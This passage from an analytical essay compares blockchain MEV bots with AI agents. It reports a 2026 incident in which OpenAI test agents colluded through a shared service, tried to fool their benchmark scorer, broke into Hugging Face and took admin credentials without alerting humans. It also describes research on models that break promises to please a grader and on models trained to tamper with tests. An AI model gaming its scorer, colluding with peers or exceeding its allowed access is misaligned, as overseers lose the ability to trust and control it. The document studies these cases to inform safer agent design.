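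Failed bots are missing from the record for a different reason. Wu and Öz found bots through their successful arbitrages, so a bot that never succeeded isn't in their data, however many attempts it made. The filter that Heimbach and colleagues used to exclude ordinary traders also removes bots that made only a few attacks. Both are sensible ways to identify bots, but they leave out many people who tried a strategy and gave up, so the record is a poor guide to how often such searches succeed.

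Finally, the researchers often participate in the market they study. The *Flash Boys 2.0* researchers released GasToken and published a post that drew people into arbitrage. Öz works at Flashbots, which runs part of the market, and Wu did some of their joint study as an intern there. These ties give researchers data and knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also mean that some of the people measuring the market helped create it.

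A few rule changes with known dates can therefore fairly be called natural experiments. The record as a whole is an unusually detailed set of observations, and the claims people draw from it vary in strength.

A few of the cases show cause and effect. The arithmetic of an exchange pool shows that a sandwich attack costs its victim money, and smaller refunds made GasToken less profitable, as intended. Base's rule changes probably also reduced scanning, though it is uncertain by how much.

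Far more of the findings are descriptive. They include the counts of sandwich attacks, the fall in searchers' profits after Flashbots launched, and the concentration of block building. Mizrach and Yoshida find that two builders now produce nearly 80 percent of Ethereum's blocks. Dollar totals are also descriptive, and Mancino and Sevim treat the best-known ones as lower bounds because many strategies go undetected.

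Other claims rest mostly on anecdote, including the early reports of copying bots and researchers' inference that flawed checks were behind the three traps. The claim that AI caused the contract thefts of 2026 is weaker still, because it depends largely on security firms' impressions.

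## What the record implies for specifying AI agents

The MEV record is useful to people who design AI agents because it combines open entry, a clear reward and real money, which a laboratory can rarely reproduce. Under these conditions, people and their programs kept finding gaps between the rules and what the designers intended, and this happened with different designers and networks.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems game their specifications to some degree, but noted that most of the clear examples came from toy environments. MEV adds examples with real victims and measurable losses, though most of them involved little AI.

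*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent whose reward covers only some of the things its principal (the person it works for) cares about. It proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed reward of this kind eventually leaves the principal arbitrarily worse off. The sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth seems to have had such a reward, which counted the profit on each trade but ignored the permissions the trade left open. The theorem assumes that nobody corrects the reward, but a bot's owner can rewrite it after a loss.

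### Bots that did what their owners wanted

The main objection to applying the MEV record to AI agents is that most of the bots did what their owners wanted, and only those caught in traps clearly failed them. On this view, the record is relevant to market design and contract security but is poor evidence about whether an AI agent will pursue the goal its developer intended.

The objection is correct that the record can't show how often a trained system learns the wrong goal, because owners wrote their bots' goals directly into code.

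But an agent that serves its owner faithfully can still harm other people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that aligning agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Making a sandwich bot more faithful to its owner wouldn't help the trader it exploits. Anyone who sends an AI agent to shop, negotiate or trade will sometimes be in that trader's position, dealing with agents that faithfully serve someone else.

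The line between a faulty environment and a faulty objective is also less clear for AI agents than for bots. On Ethereum, people who didn't know each other wrote the environment and the bots' objectives separately. A company that trains an agent to write software supplies the tasks, the tests that grade the agent's work and the computer they run on, so a flaw in any of these can change what the agent is rewarded for.

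### How AI agents differ from bots

A list of known MEV strategies is a poor guide to what a general-purpose agent might try. Such an agent can consider anything its tools allow, including breaking into an exchange's email, an option that a bot built to look for price gaps on Base doesn't have.

Another difference is that training changes the agent. If a loophole makes money for a bot with fixed code, the owner may build more bots like it, but the bot stays the same. An agent rewarded for exploiting a loophole during training could learn a general habit of exploiting loopholes, as well as that particular trick.

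People devised most of the strategies in the MEV record, so it may show only what ingenious people do with fast software. Contract-exploit tests make it hard to argue that AI agents lack the skill, but the agents may be more or less restrained than people. Bot owners can face prosecution, and some have returned money they could have kept. An AI agent's restraint depends on its training, so the MEV record can't show how far it would hold back.

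Other differences suggest that the record exaggerates the danger. Public blockchains let anyone take part anonymously, make trades final, and pay whoever finds a flaw first. A company running its own agents can choose which ones to admit, log what they do, and stop them. The record therefore applies best to agents in open markets and much less to an office assistant that can only read a calendar.

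### Comparisons already in print

In 2016, Vitalik Buterin said that the two fields were both trying to regulate "a very complex and very smart system" with a simple, inflexible one. *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol*, the programme of a May 2023 workshop, quotes the remark.

Philip Daian made the most direct comparison at that workshop, in a talk on "the parallels between MEV alignment and AI alignment". Daian proposed using cryptocurrencies as a realistic and extremely adversarial place to test assumptions about how agents behave. Daian's slides, *MEV for AI people*, call aligned incentives "necessary but not sufficient" for alignment. In the same programme, another speaker, Xinyuan Sun, went further and equated reducing MEV's harms with solving cooperative AI and a large part of AI alignment.

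These sources are abstracts and slides, so they give little argument for their claims. The testing-ground proposal holds up well, since Base's rule changes showed how bots respond to new fees and smaller block slices. Daian's claim, in the slides, that aligning MEV across domains would imply AI alignment is much harder to defend, because an exchange can pay bots to keep its prices accurate without affecting what a language model learned in training.

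Buterin returned to the subject in January 2024. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) reports that he considered AI as a participant in a system, as an interface to it, as its rules, and as a goal in itself. He thought the most promising uses would keep the existing mechanism and replace the individual players with AIs, and he called these uses "the easiest to get right", according to The Block. The link to MEV is slight, but the MEV record gives a reason for caution, because a mechanism can need redesigning even when only its players change. Very low fees on Base, for example, suited people making a few trades but also attracted the scanning bots.

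The paper by Hammond and colleagues also has only a slight connection to MEV. Its main financial example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The paper also discusses selection pressures, or how competition and training favour some kinds of agent over others, which is closer to what happened on Base.

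*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev et al., 2025) considers markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It calls such a market a sandbox, and uses "permeability" for how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. It argues for setting up guardrails in advance because people often won't be able to supervise the agents in real time. This argument doesn't depend on MEV either, but the theft from K3 Capital's vault illustrates it, since the theft was over before K3 could pause the vault.

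The most technical extension comes from *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), which defines generative extractable value (GEV) for markets where participants use language models. In simplified notation:

GEV = max V(ordering, messages, context) − max V(honest)

V is the value one party can expect to capture, before subtracting the cost of gaining any control. The first term is the most it could get if it controlled the order of transactions, the messages the other side's model reads, and the material that model looks up. The second term is the most it could get by keeping to its proper role.

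Suppose an AI agent is selling a used machine, and an honest buyer would gain $100 from the deal. Control over ordering would raise the gain to $130, misleading messages would raise it to $250, and a false price list that the agent consults would raise it to $600. GEV is then $500, and only the $30 from ordering corresponds to MEV. The other $470 would be harder to measure, because a blockchain records the order of transactions but not what a model read before agreeing to one.

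### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they shared a software installation service that did not separate its users. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack.

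Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the right string without solving the task. They didn't expect this to be enough, because they thought the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented, and the attack grew out of that effort.

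Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that this was usually not their main reason.

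Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

Unlike most MEV, this behaviour defeated its operator's purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure whether the agents could exploit software, but many of them tried to get a passing score without doing so. The environment was also faulty, and better isolation or solvable tasks might have prevented this attack. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

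Another difference is that MEV bots can usually run a trial against the actual contract, whereas these agents had to guess how the scorer worked. Their wrong guess caused much of the damage. Publishing the scoring rules might have removed the motive for the attack, but it would also have shown the agents that their shortcut worked.

The bots and the agents also had different incentives to cooperate. Bots in the fee wars competed for prizes that only one could win. An agent that found a way to fool the scorer lost nothing by sharing it, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Competition uses up much of the profit from MEV, but a developer can't rely on it to limit agents that aren't competing for the same rewards.

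The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI models to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype not intended for release, so the incident is weak evidence of how often released models would behave this way.

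### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a faulty objective inside a model. It starts from the problem that a model pursuing what its developers intend and one pursuing a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Similarly, for the bots caught in traps, passing a profit test and making lasting profit looked the same until somebody made them differ.

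To separate the two motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently.

They applied this to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or fail to complete a coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

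| What the documents led the model to believe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. In separate tests of coding style, the model also generally sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to all documents.

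Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded tampering with the tests. In one style test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test tampering, which suggests that the models had learned a broader tendency to please graders.

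The evidence of a rise during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, it indicates that a loophole in a training environment can affect how a model behaves where the loophole doesn't exist, which the evidence from MEV bots doesn't settle.

### Assumptions and tolerances

Several practical recommendations follow from the cases. Most are established practice in software or finance, and applying them to AI agents is partly inference.

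Designers should turn assumptions into conditions that the system enforces, as MakerDAO did when it redesigned its auctions. OpenAI's test, by contrast, assumed that agents were isolated and tasks were solvable. Programmers routinely write checks that halt a program when a necessary condition fails, though extending this practice to the behaviour of other agents is an inference. An AI agent auctioning surplus stock could require at least two bidders, but a minimum price would be harder to fake because one buyer could pose as two.

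The impossible ExploitGym tasks suggest a related rule, also an inference. An agent that reports that a task can't be done should score higher than one that gives up. Otherwise, an agent facing an impossible task can only improve its score by cheating.

Designers should also expect other parties to exploit all of the tolerance an agent is given, as sandwich bots do with a trader's price limit. If a purchasing agent places 1,000 orders of $200 each and may pay up to 5 percent over the quoted price, its owner should budget for $10,000 in extra costs, even if ordinary price changes would add only $500.

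Traders on Ethereum already tighten or hide their limits. With an AI agent, a seller might also talk it into revealing its limit. One possible remedy, inferred from the sandwich cases, is to keep the limit from the negotiating agent and have a separate program reject any deal that exceeds it.

### Permissions and adversarial tests

Limiting what a program can access is one of the oldest rules in computer security. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (2025) warns that agents with excessive privileges can leave users with emptied wallets, and that mistakes on a blockchain may have lasting financial consequences.

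The June 2026 trap relied on leftover permissions building up. If an agent may authorize $100 per transaction and leaves 50 of these permissions open, $5,000 is at risk. A cap should therefore apply to the total amount outstanding as well as to each new permission, and unused permissions should expire.

Companies routinely pay people to attack their contracts and other software to find flaws. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers still tested AI systems mostly in isolation, and recommended testing agents against varied opponents, including malicious ones. The traps support this advice, because the bots' trial runs included no opponent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that treating MEV as an edge case is "a reliable path to systematic value leakage" for an agent that trades repeatedly at machine speed.

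AI agents, unlike simple bots, can recognize an adversarial test, so a good result may reflect the model's prediction of what the tester wants to see. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preference.

### Shared resources and the aftermath of a fix

Agents should pay for the shared resources they use, as Base's minimum fee requires. Charging for computation and limiting requests are established practices. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might limit the number of interacting agents in the most important systems with methods similar to congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads.

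A price is less certain to change an AI agent's behaviour. Bots respond to fees because their owners lose money, but an AI agent may have no reason to save a budget that expires with its task. In the ExploitGym runs, agents recruiting for risky experiments looked for volunteers with little budget left. A firm limit on use, or a reward that accounts for spending, would probably work better than a price alone.

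Developers also need to watch where activity goes after a fix. On Base, for example, most scanning bots disappeared after Flashblocks, but failed attempts did not fall at first. Monitoring after a fix is ordinary security practice, but predictions from the MEV record about what AI agents will do next are inferences.

The Hugging Face incident may be a parallel. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and by that day the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own software service and obtained administrator credentials for it. Wijk and colleagues don't establish that one event caused the other, and many agents' runs had already ended the day before. After the period the researchers studied, a later group of agents found the same message board and adopted methods that earlier agents had left there, so replacing the agents would not have been enough without also removing what they had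 written.
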